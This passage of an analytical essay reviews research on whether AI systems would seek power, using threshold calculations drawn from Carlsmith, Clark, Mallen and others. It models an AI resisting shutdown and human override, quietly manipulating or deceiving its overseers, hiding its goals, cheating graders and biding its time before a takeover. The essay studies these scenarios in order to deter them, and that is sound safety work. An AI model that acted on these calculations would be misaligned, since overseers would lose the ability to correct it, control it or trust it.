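Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) reaches a more sceptical conclusion using similar formal tools. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and supposes that we know nothing about her desires. He treats how much she values one possible world as independent of how much she values any other. He then asks which choices she is biased towards, meaning that she is more likely to make them than if she picked among her options at random.

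He finds that Sia is biased toward leaving less up to chance, preserving her present desires, and making choices that give her more choices later. He finds no bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He thinks the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's fear that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

His reasoning is easier to follow if we think of Sia as choosing a complete plan. Given any two plans, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. In the hub example there are four plans, one for each final state, and three of them go through the hub, so she goes there 75 percent of the time. This matches the result of Turner and colleagues. But gathering power first often involves uncertainty, and Sia's bias against chance then makes her less likely to do it. Suppose each plan through the hub is a coin toss between two worlds, the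 dead end is certain, and Sia's values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Averaging two unrelated values tends to produce a middling result, which is less likely to be the best of the four. The share of desires that favor the hub falls from 75 percent to about 70 percent.

One could reply that an agent that wants more choices later should also want to survive and gather resources, since dying or running out of resources would leave it few choices. That seems right in simple cases like the hub, but the bias may be small, and in more complicated cases it competes with the bias against chance. Gallow also argues that taking over from humans might not preserve Sia's options, because she would have fewer agents to interact with.

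His assumption of independence is also questionable, because real agents usually value similar worlds similarly. This could change the results a lot. If the three states behind the hub all had the same value for Sia, they would count as one option, and only half of her possible desires would favor the hub. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, challenges the bias toward preserving desires, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

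### When power gives a clear ranking

Tarsney's setting is more general because he does not assume that an agent collects rewards step by step. He defines a random agent as one that maximises expected utility but whose final goals we know almost nothing about. We have no reason to think it prefers any given outcome to another, we can't rule out any particular set of preferences, and we assume only that it isn't indifferent to everything. He then asks how likely such an agent is to choose the more powerful of two positions.

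How likely a random agent is to choose one position over another depends on how the positions differ. If one offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it, but might be indifferent. If it expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, so that the agent can always shift a little more probability from a worse outcome to a better one, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. General-purpose resources such as money and computing power come close to expanding possibilities in this way, although Tarsney admits that treating them as useful for every possible end is an idealisation.

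Most real choices, like the bank account with daily audits, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what a random agent will tend to do. In his proof, an agent chooses between the power to rule out one outcome and the power to make one outcome more likely. With four possible outcomes, the numbers are as follows:

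| | Agent that dislikes only one outcome | Agent that likes only one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to a 1/2 chance, leaving 1/6 for each of the others | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The figures are expected utilities, with 1 for an outcome the agent likes and 0 for one it doesn't. The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one outcome it dislikes, while the hard-to-please agent wants the means to bring about the one outcome it likes, and neither kind of power is greater in general.

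This problem matters less when an agent might gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could do better, whatever its goals, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting it would be tempted to try unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like ours, in which even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. He thinks the theory may be of relatively little use for predicting what an AI would do in such a world.

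An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any toppings another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others are unable to stop it.

### From theorems to trained systems

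Turner and colleagues' theorems concern optimal policies in finite worlds. They note that trained systems are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world. They say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. The claim that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture, and they do not yet know when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others.

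Another gap lies between the reward a system receives in training and the goals it ends up with. Thorstad noted in 2024 that a system trained on a simple reward may develop a complicated internal structure that pursues something else. Turner has since gone further, calling it a misconception that reward functions specify an AI's goals. In his later view, reward is a tool that reshapes the system during training. The theorem still holds, because it applies to an agent with a given goal however the agent acquired it. But we can no longer infer an AI's goal from its training reward and then apply the theorem.

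Later work tried to narrow these gaps. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) extended the approach to "retargetable" decision-makers, meaning those whose behavior people can redirect by changing a parameter. These decision-makers need not be perfect optimizers. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) extended the approach to trained agents.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, aims his objections at the original theorems but expects many of them to carry over to these extensions. He distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue, and argues that the theorems fall well short of showing that AIs would pursue enough power to disempower humanity. They show at most that agents with many goals would avoid shutdown and keep their options open, and an agent could do both in order to save the whales.

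He also argues that the threat may be easy to remove. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, in which it counts sheep. If Dreamland has nine final states and the hub has three, then nine of the twelve final states lie in Dreamland, and by the same counting three goals in four favor going there. If we accept this result, adding Dreamland is an easy way to make AIs safe. One could object that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that means giving up on counting states as a guide to what agents will do.

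The reply seems right, but it weakens the convergence view less than Thorstad suggests. An agent that is indifferent between the nine states will treat Dreamland as a single dead end. The hub is then again the better choice for three goals in four, as long as the agent values the hub's own three states differently. An agent that cares about the outside world probably would, since it can bring about very different outcomes there. But this is an assumption about the agent's goals, which the symmetry argument was supposed not to need.

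A further weakness of swapping rewards is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on a reshuffled version of them. Thorstad considers a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more reshufflings that favor crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an AI trained with reasonable care may be very unlikely to end up with most of the goals that the theorem counts.

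Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They note that some of the reshuffled goals may be more likely than others in practice and that designers try to choose good rewards, but they warn that it may be hard to find goals that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney, writing after Thorstad's first paper, also accepts that he has not shown that real AIs' goals resemble random ones. He adds that even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking tendencies in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He is right, but the 50/50 figure would need evidence about what goals training produces.

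None of this supports the view that AI systems seek power only when constrained. The prediction that a free AI will head for the hub and the prediction that a threatened AI will resist shutdown both come from the same count of goals, so if the count can't establish the first, it can't establish the second.

Thorstad also doubts that an AI clever enough to overpower humanity would have so little grasp of morality. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. Its answer is good evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it had goals of its own and a real opportunity to advance them.

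Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *Philosophy of AI*, treat the strength of convergence arguments as an open question. They observe that a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about people in other countries, and that an AI might likewise want power but not enough to seek human extinction. The protection that modest concern gives depends on how much the AI stands to gain. In the numerical example for Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, 3 points of concern for a region did not protect it from an agent that could gain 4.

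## When seeking power is worth it: how restrictions push both ways

Almost everyone could use more money, but few people rob banks. Thorstad writes that he would not rob one tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He uses the example to challenge Bostrom's inference from what would be useful to agents to what they are likely to pursue. Even if power would help with one goal, whether an agent will pursue it depends on everything the agent cares about, and most agents won't give up all their other goals for the sake of one.

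The amount of power matters too. Thorstad points out that most people want a salary, far fewer would steal, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose 2021 report on power-seeking AI was among the works Thorstad criticised, agrees that an agent will not necessarily seek power just because power is useful to it. He thinks power-seeking depends on an agent's capabilities, goals and circumstances together. Like Levinstein and Rushing's mathematician, most people would cross the street for a billion-dollar cheque but would not devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, even though they want money just as much in both cases. Likewise, an AI that ignores power today might seek it once it became easy to get, without any change in its goals. Carlsmith has since called the report's discussion of instrumental convergence one of its weakest parts, and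 he gave a more careful account in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024).

### What an attempt requires

Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) refines the framework, setting out three kinds of prerequisite for "going rogue", his term for something close to unsanctioned power-seeking.

To meet the agency prerequisites, the AI must be able to make plans, act on them in the case at hand, and stick to them for long enough. A chatbot might write a good business plan on request without choosing its words by predicting their consequences. The AI must also consider seeking power. An assistant sent for coffee will not normally think of taking over the world to secure it, and would reject the idea if it did. Carlsmith contrasts this with a sociopath who would happily rob an elderly neighbour but has not thought of it. This is a much weaker kind of safety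 because he may think of it later.

The motivation prerequisites are that the AI cares about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from stolen computing power but have no time to steal it. Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet most of these conditions, because they want systems that can run projects by themselves. He is less sure about the time horizon, since he sees no strong commercial case for an AI that cares about the entire future.

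An AI can meet or fail all of these conditions whether or not anyone restricts it. Restrictions matter mainly for the incentive prerequisite, which requires the AI to prefer its best plan for going rogue to its benign alternative, the best outcome it can expect without unsanctioned power-seeking. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

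### The threshold

These considerations can be put into a simple rule. Let *p* be the agent's own estimate of its chance of success, *S* the value it places on succeeding, *F* the value of failing, and *B* the value of its benign alternative. *S* and *F* include whatever the agent dislikes about making the attempt. An attempt is worth *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* on average. If success is better than failure, this is more than *B* when

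*p* > (*B* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*)

Suppose the employee values her normal life at 60, life on the run with the money at 80, and getting caught at 0. She should steal only if her chance of success is above 75 percent.

Now suppose a misaligned AI values a successful grab for power at 100 and failure at 0. Under tight restrictions, its benign alternative is worth 5, so it should try whenever its chance of success is above 5 percent. If people free it to earn money and pursue its own projects, its benign alternative is worth 40. It then has more to lose, and should try only if its chance of success is above 40 percent. The constraint-only view is right about this, and Barnett relies on the same point in his case for AI freedom, when he argues that trade would usually serve an AI better than war.

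But freedom also raises the chance of success, because an AI with money, contracts and its own servers can do things that a confined one can't. The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure them for a real system.

| The AI's situation | Benign alternative | Chance of success | Average value of an attempt | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and well guarded | 5 | 3% | 3 | Holds back |
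| Restricted and poorly guarded | 5 | 10% | 10 | Attempts |
| Free, with few new openings | 40 | 10% | 10 | Holds back |
| Free, with many new openings | 40 | 45% | 45 | Attempts |

Freeing the poorly guarded AI prevents an attempt if it gives the AI few new openings, as the constraint-only view predicts. But if freeing the well-guarded AI raises its chance of success from 3 to 45 percent, it provokes an attempt. This AI had more to gain while it was restricted, because success would have improved its position by 95 points, compared with 60 once it was freed. It held back only because it would probably have failed, so restrictions can strengthen an AI's motive to seek power and still keep it from trying.

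In this example, freedom adds 35 points to the value of the benign alternative. Freedom therefore makes an attempt to gain power more attractive if it raises the chance of success by more than 35 percentage points, and less attractive if it raises that chance by less. People who argue about AI freedom in general terms often assume, without saying so, that one of these effects is larger.

The constraint-only view is strongest when an AI has nothing to lose. If the AI expects deletion whatever it does, its benign alternative is no better than failure, so the threshold falls to zero and any chance of success is worth taking. A developer that promised to store the model instead of deleting it might raise the benign alternative to 5 without giving the AI any new means of acting. If the AI believed the promise, this would be an easy improvement, and people who hold the convergence view would have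 no reason to oppose it.

Overseers could also punish failed attempts to seek power. If failure is worth −50 to the restricted AI instead of 0, its threshold rises from 5 percent to about 37 percent. Carlsmith warns against relying on punishment, on ethical and practical grounds. One practical problem is that the AI may expect punishment even if it behaves. If it thinks its overseers would wrongly impose the same penalty half the time, the value of behaving drops to −22.5 and the threshold falls back to about 18 percent.

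Training can also help. Suppose training makes an AI dislike lying and stealing so much that it loses 30 points for any attempt, whether or not it succeeds. The thresholds become 35 percent under restriction and 70 percent under freedom, so even the freed AI with a 45 percent chance of success would hold back. Carlsmith compares this to how societies prevent crime, partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong.

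### Guards and rewards

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes between blocking an AI's routes to power, which lowers *p*, and rewarding cooperation, which raises *B*, though neither is simple.

Blocking works only while the overseers can recognise bad actions and check enough of them. A very capable AI may use strategies that people would not have thought of and can't recognise while they are happening. Even if the overseers could recognise every bad action, they may not be able to check every action. If they check one action in ten at random and the AI needs only three, all three will escape checking about 73 percent of the time. This is a serious weakness of heavy restriction, because an AI whose benign alternative is worth only 5 needs only a small chance of success to make seeking power worthwhile.

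A reward has to improve the benign alternative by more than it improves the attempt. Carlsmith suggests paying AIs in things like money or computing power, since people may not know what an AI wants but can expect these to be useful for most goals. However, they are also useful for taking over. Suppose a payment raises the restricted AI's benign alternative from 5 to 20, but the AI can spend it on servers and accomplices, which raises its chance of success from 3 to 25 percent. The payment then causes the attempt it was meant to prevent. If the developer instead holds the money until it has verified the AI's work, the chance stays at 3 percent and the AI has a better reason to cooperate.

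### When success is nearly certain

Many of the best-known arguments about AI takeover concern an AI so capable that it would almost certainly succeed. If its chance of success is 99 percent, and success and failure are still worth 100 and 0, the AI would hold back only if the benign alternative were worth at least 99. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in their replies to critics of *AI Survival Stories* that deterrence requires roughly comparable power, so people may be unable to deter a vastly stronger AI. Carlsmith acknowledges that rewards have the same weakness.

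He argues that the classic case for expecting takeover depends heavily on this assumption. He uses Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to keep checking that it has. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 percent sure that its paperclip exists, and that a failed takeover would get the paperclip destroyed. Taking over could add at most 0.1 percentage points of certainty, so even a 1 percent chance of failure makes it a bad idea, although the AI has a use for power and isn't completely satisfied.

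An easy takeover may also be unattractive. Someone who would gladly accept a peaceful kingdom as a gift might not want it if they had to destroy it with nuclear weapons to get it. An AI that needed other AIs' help would have to share what it gained with them. Carlsmith thinks there is no very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking from AIs that can't take over easily and in many different ways. He instead sees a list of difficulties, which becomes more worrying as takeover gets easier.

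Even so, a weak AI may cooperate only until it is stronger, as Bostrom warned, because behaving well now may give it a better chance to seize power later. Suppose the poorly guarded AI has a 10 percent chance of success today but expects a 50 percent chance next year if it behaves well until then. Waiting is worth up to 50 points to it, compared with 10 for acting now, so it will cooperate this year. A freed AI might do the same if it expected its own chances to improve.

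### Human override as a cost

So far we have assumed the value of each option. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to derive one part of that value from very few assumptions. He considers human override, the power to change an AI's goal or switch it off. As with Russell's coffee robot, the possibility of an override lowers the AI's expected success at any goal that takes time and needs the AI to keep running.

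Suppose an AI would score 100 if nobody ever intervened, but there is a 10 percent chance that people will, which would lower its score by 60 points on average. The possibility of intervention then reduces its expected score by 6 points, to 94. Halving the chance of intervention would raise its expected score by 3 points. Clark admits that the result is nearly true by definition, given its conditions.

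The most important condition is that the AI sees no benefit in correction. An AI that is unsure of its goal might treat a shutdown as evidence that it was doing the wrong thing. Even an AI that is certain of its goal might expect people to catch its mistakes. If those corrections were worth 8 points to the AI in our example, the override would be worth keeping. Clark's main claim therefore covers only AIs that see human intervention as pure interference, and he accepts that nobody knows how common such AIs will be.

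Clark also separates the motive from what the AI does about it. The AI could put up with the override, make itself hard to replace, influence its overseers, or try to remove them. Removal is often a bad choice, because people also supply electricity, hardware and maintenance. If the AI would lose 20 points without these, getting rid of people to save 6 would leave it worse off, even if the attempt itself used up no points and was certain to work. Quiet influence may be more attractive. Suppose the AI gives up half a point to run a campaign that has an even chance of saving it 4 points, but discovery would lead to an override that loses it 60. The campaign loses about 1.2 points on average if the risk of discovery is 5 percent, but gains almost 1 if the risk is 1 percent. Clark points out that companies often lobby their regulators but rarely try to abolish them.

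An AI with a benevolent goal may still have a motive to seek power. Clark supposes that about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people, working in AI laboratories and regulatory agencies, can override the AI. If the AI simply added up everyone's welfare, and counted manipulation as harming only the people it manipulated, manipulating all 20,000 would reduce the total by at most about 2.5 millionths, which would hardly deter it. The argument fails if the AI treats manipulation as forbidden, or counts the harm to everyone else when their overseers lose real control.

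Clark also tested whether current models could work out the argument. He gave eight models from different developers the premises without the technical vocabulary and asked what followed. In a pilot, none met his criteria, partly because he required an explicit statement that the reasoning did not depend on the goal. He then revised the premises and scoring and collected 79 answers, about ten per model. Six of the eight models usually reached the full conclusion, including that the AI has a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. The test shows that these models can easily find the argument when given the premises, one of which was that correction has no value. As Clark says, it is not evidence that they want to avoid oversight.

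Human control can give an AI a motive to seek power even when the AI has a lot of freedom, because people need only be able and somewhat likely to intervene. A company could let its AI own property and choose its work, and the AI would still have this motive as long as the company might switch it off. The link to human control therefore supports the constraint-only view less than its defenders might think.

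If people give up the override altogether, the AI in the example gains 6 points and no longer has any reason to manage its overseers. Clark notes, however, that hardware failure, rival agents and exhausted resources also hinder any goal that takes time. Suppose seizing more computing power would raise the AI's score from 100 to 115, while a failed attempt would leave it with 40. The AI would still have a reason to seize it. Giving up the override raises the chance of success the AI needs to justify an attempt from 72 percent to 80 percent, because it now has slightly more to lose. But it also removes one of the main things that could make the attempt fail, so the override deters some power-seeking even as it motivates some.

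A less drastic remedy, which lets people keep the off switch, follows from Clark's own reasoning. If people rarely have cause to intervene, the AI loses almost nothing by leaving the override in place, so escaping it isn't worth a major effort. This works well for an AI whose goals people would approve of. But people who knew a misaligned AI's goals would have good cause to intervene, so the AI could make intervention equally unlikely only by hiding its goals.

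### When the benign alternative is worth almost nothing

The case for freedom assumes that a misaligned AI would value what people could offer it. One commenter on Carlsmith's 2024 essay doubts this, and thinks the best benign alternative would be worth "very close to zero" to such an AI. The commenter expects the AI's values to have almost nothing in common with ours, and doesn't expect people to succeed in making a binding commitment to share the long-term future with it.

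If that is right, giving an AI more freedom does little to discourage it from seeking power. Suppose the benign alternative is worth 0.01 to the AI under restriction and 0.1 when it is free, with success still worth 100 and failure 0. The AI would then seek power if its chance of success were above one in 10,000 under restriction, or one in 1,000 when free. An AI with any serious chance of success would try in either case, so people should focus almost entirely on keeping that chance low. Threatening it with something worse than failure might work in principle, but it would mean threatening whatever the AI cares about, which is the sort of punishment Carlsmith warns against.

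How close the threshold is to zero depends on how the AI values resources. Suppose it can earn a million units lawfully, would get a hundred billion billion by taking over, and would be left with one unit if it failed. If it values every unit equally, it should attempt a takeover at any chance of success above one in a hundred trillion. If its utility is the logarithm of what it holds, as with the logarithmic agent described earlier, the threshold is 30 percent. Both AIs always prefer more, and both have the same lawful offer. The commenter's objection is therefore very strong for the AI that values every unit equally, but much weaker for the logarithmic one, which a good lawful offer could deter unless its chance of success was high.

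## Whether an AI could have enough

The constraint-only view is true only if AIs stop wanting more power once nobody constrains them. The modest agent in the computing-power example behaved this way, taking 10 units when its cap came off and leaving the rest. Its preference was satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources could fully satisfy it. Safety researchers disagree about whether a real AI's preferences would be satiable, and about how much it would matter if one or two of them weren't.

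### Satisfying cheap preferences

The best argument that an AI could have enough comes from Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in March 2026, he argues that some of the preferences developers never meant to instil would take very little to satisfy. For example, an AI might want a grader to give its work a high score, and the developers could award that score. If they refuse, the AI may be able to get it only by cheating, so a fairly harmless preference would give it a reason to deceive them.

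Mallen compares this to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they could not eat otherwise, but hunger is compatible with being a good person because most people can get a meal honestly. His other example is a hungry dog, which works hard for a trainer who is watching it and controls the food. If the dog is out of sight, or has found a spilled bag of food, hunger makes it less helpful. He expects some of the most important AI work, such as safety research that people can't easily check, to resemble the case where the dog is out of sight.

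His procedure for finding the right payment starts with an ordinary task. The developers fix a neutral outcome, such as no payment, which the AI gets if they catch it misbehaving, and choose a satiation level, say 0.99. They then offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most and a 1 percent chance of the neutral outcome. They adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. On a scale where the neutral outcome is 0 and the best cheap outcome is 1, that payment is worth about 0.99 to the AI. After repeating this on many kinds of task, the developers pay the AI at that level whenever they don't catch it undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

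The offers have to be real, which limits what developers can test. If an AI wants developers to store its weights (the numbers that make up the model) permanently, they will either do it or not, so they can't honestly offer different amounts.

Mallen tried a version of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, after giving it a draft of his essay. He asked it about the Stamp Act's role in the American Revolution. He also offered it either a $50 donation to a charity of its choice, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one run, the model picked the donation but denied having any lasting desire for money, praise or continued existence. This choice showed little, because he had accidentally made the donation at least as good as the gamble. In the other run, he corrected the mistake, and the model declined to choose.

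Two runs are too few to show whether the model has preferences of this kind. A model that has just read an essay about unintended preferences may also have some reason to deny having any. In the second run, a summary of the model's reasoning included the remark that it was not "a reward-seeker that secretly wants a number to go up", which suggested to Mallen that the model considered such preferences unwelcome. He thinks the difficulty of finding out what an AI wants is probably the biggest current obstacle to his proposal.

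### When a satisfied AI would still rebel

Suppose the developers have found the right thing to give the AI, worth 0.99 to it, and the AI is 90 percent confident that they will keep giving it. Cooperation is then worth 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. A successful takeover would get the AI the best outcome that is easy to provide, worth 1, and a failed one would get it nothing. By the threshold rule, the AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 89 percent. If the developers gave it only a fifth of what it wanted, with the same confidence that they would continue, the threshold would be 18 percent.

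The calculation assumes that the AI has only cheap preferences, but Mallen concedes that it may have others. Suppose a takeover would also advance an ambitious goal worth another 4 points, and cooperation would not. A successful takeover would then be worth 5 points, and the threshold would drop to 18 percent even though the payment hasn't changed. Satisfying the cheap preferences could even make such an AI behave worse, because they would compete less with the ambitious goal for control of its behavior. Mallen compares this to feeding people who are fundamentally opposed to a regime, which gives them more time and energy to organise a rebellion.

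A very capable AI might also be more than 89 percent sure of success. Mallen doubts that a vastly superintelligent AI would stay content under its developers' control unless it mostly shared their aims. A weaker AI could make the attempt because it overestimated its chances, and he thinks overconfidence may be common in present systems. The AI may also not believe the promise. Developers have a lot of control over what an AI believes, so it has reason to doubt any evidence that they have paid it in the past. If its confidence in the promise fell to 30 percent, the threshold would also fall to roughly 30 percent.

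Satisfying an AI could also make it less useful. An AI that already has 99 percent of what it wants has only 1 percent left to gain from a bonus, so it may stop trying when a task gets hard. The developers could train it to try harder, but Mallen worries that this might produce something like "hedonic adaptation", the human tendency to get used to good things. What the AI already gets would then no longer satisfy it.

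The proposal supports the idea that an AI could have enough, but it does not fit well with the constraint-only view. The satisfied AI is still constrained, since its developers can monitor it, retrain it and stop rewarding it, yet it has little reason to rebel because it already has nearly everything it wants. An AI with full legal freedom but no way to get a high score would have more reason to cheat. For AIs of this kind, satisfaction matters more than freedom, although freedom may sometimes be how they become satisfied.

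### Three sources of endless appetite

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (a co-author of the Bit Universe paper) think an AI would probably never be satisfied enough to leave people alone. *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from human preferences. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen don't stockpile it. The desire to get rich or improve the world is harder to satisfy. Someone with both kinds of preference is insatiable overall, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with many complicated preferences to have at least one that can never be fully satisfied.

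One insatiable preference does make the total insatiable, but its effect on behavior depends on how much it can add to that total. Suppose cooperation gives an AI 98 points from its satiable preferences, and a failed takeover would lose them all. If the insatiable preference could add at most 2 points, even with unlimited resources, a takeover would be worth attempting only if its chance of success were above 98 percent. Now suppose the preference adds a millionth of a point for every star the AI controls, without limit. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and controlling them all would add at least 100,000 points, so a one in 1,000 chance of success would be enough. A preference too weak to notice in a laboratory could therefore dominate the AI's decisions once it could gain control of stars.

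Uncertainty about whether it has met its goal can also make an AI want more. Bostrom describes an AI that takes over the world to keep checking its one paperclip. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, gives a version with ten paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about an AI that only wants to paint a particular car red.

Carlsmith replied that such a small gain in certainty isn't worth even a slight risk of failure. If the AI values success at 1, and more checking would raise its chance of having succeeded from 99.9 to 99.99 percent, its expected gain is 0.0009. That justifies using extra computers if the AI gives up nothing to get them, but not if seizing them carries a 1 percent risk that people will destroy the paperclips, an expected loss of about 0.01. The table shows how quickly the tolerable risk shrinks as the AI becomes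 more certain.

| Chance that the goal is met | Chance after more checking | Gain | Largest risk of losing everything worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.009 | about 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.0009 | about 0.09% |
| 99.99% | 99.999% | 0.00009 | about 0.009% |

The desire for more resources never reaches zero, but it soon becomes too weak to justify any serious risk. Any other goal that needed the same computers would also outweigh it. This reply is strong as long as people can resist, but it fails for an AI that could take the resources with almost no risk or effort, and Bostrom expected gathering resources to keep getting easier as technology improved. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many people who seem lazy will eagerly grab resources in a board game, and they attribute these people's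 modesty elsewhere to a lack of easy options.

A deadline can also remove an AI's motive to keep checking whether it has met its goal. If the AI cares only about whether ten paperclips exist at noon today, nothing it does after noon can help. A goal of making them "as soon as possible" gives less protection, because the AI may still gain from making sure later that it succeeded.

The last source is the wish to protect something for ever. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that gathers matter and builds defences in case distant aliens arrive in millions of years. Such an AI would be responding to its exposure to a possible threat, even if no human had ever restricted it. The strength of its motive depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. If what it wants to protect has a one-in-a-million chance of being lost each year, the risk over ten years is only one in 100,000, and an AI that cared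 only about the next decade would gain almost nothing from perfect defences. Over a million years the risk is 63 percent, and an AI that cared about that whole period would want very good defences.

### Agents that aim for "good enough"

An AI could instead stop at a result that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing and thought people usually make decisions this way. An agent that always looks for the best available result is called a maximiser.

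In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong (2011) argued that we should expect satisficers, which need only reach a set level of expected utility, to be as dangerous as maximisers. If a satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way to reach that level, because a maximiser will find and carry out a suitable plan.

A reader of the post gave an example. Sally, who is satisfied with an expected 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer, she knows she would accept the 9, so she expects 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would turn down the 9 to get 10, and so would expect 9. Sally therefore meets her target only by becoming a maximiser before the coin toss.

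Other readers objected that the example works only because Sally values the tenth paperclip. If she had no use for more than 9, she would expect 8.5 either way, so she would have no reason to change. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximiser with an upper limit on its utility, and he had earlier warned that it might obsessively count its paperclips. But obsessive counting is another case of the uncertainty problem, and the AI would risk very little to keep counting.

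A worse problem for satisficers is that stopping at "good enough" doesn't determine which good-enough option the agent will pick. One reader pointed out that a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of getting 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since the expected number is 10. If asking politely for paperclips and conquering the world both reach the target, the satisficer has no reason to prefer asking. To make it safe, designers would have to add a reason, such as a dislike of side effects or of breaking rules.

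Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*. They imagine a very lazy person who gets the chance to create a much harder-working servant. The person's laziness wouldn't limit how much gets done, because the servant would do all the work. In *Can we just make it lazy?* they summarise the point as "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium". They accept that developers could train a language model to talk and act like an easily satisfied person, but predict that the trait wouldn't last in an AI that could do something like cure cancer. They also doubt that companies would try, since lazy AIs are less profitable.

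The servant argument is weaker than it looks when the AI has something to lose. An AI that built a harder-working one would face much the same problem that people face with AI, because the new AI might take its resources or provoke people into shutting both of them down. An AI that was content with its position would therefore have good reason not to build one, but an AI that had not yet reached its target, like Sally, might take the risk. The prediction that laziness won't survive training for difficult work is harder to assess because nobody has built the systems it concerns.

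### Risk aversion

An AI that always wants more may still be unwilling to gamble for it. An agent is risk-averse in resources if, for example, it would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AIs to be like this in case they turn out misaligned. They recommend approximating the utility function

u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

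where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and α (alpha) sets how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Utility always rises with wealth but never gets above 1. In the strict sense this AI could never have enough, but if α is 0.01, it gets 98 percent of the highest possible utility from its first $394.

Suppose a risk-averse AI values the whole universe at about 1 and nothing at 0. If it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and would be left with nothing if it failed, an attempt is worth about 0.5. If people promise it $394, which it values at about 0.98, and it thinks they are 51 percent likely to pay, cooperation is worth about 0.51 × 0.98, which is very slightly more than 0.5 before rounding. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that the same sum, spread out as a wage, comes to about ten cents a day. A risk-neutral AI, which cares only about the average amount it gets, would want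 more than half the universe in return for cooperating. The calculation for the risk-averse AI has the same form as Mallen's, with a satiation level of 0.98 and trust of 0.51, although this AI always wants more.

No payment will persuade the AI to cooperate if it thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, because even an enormous sum gives it a utility of at most 1. Too much risk aversion is also a problem. If α were 1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of getting away with it than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394.

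Thornley and MacAskill also think a clever AI would not reason its way out of these preferences, odd as they seem, because it already maximises expected utility and has none of the inconsistencies that would let others exploit it. This is a good answer to the claim that easily satisfied AIs are unstable, at least for AIs of this kind, since such an AI has nothing to gain from rewriting its preferences. But developers may not be able to produce one, because they can train an AI only on small gambles and need it to behave the same way when the prize is control of the world.

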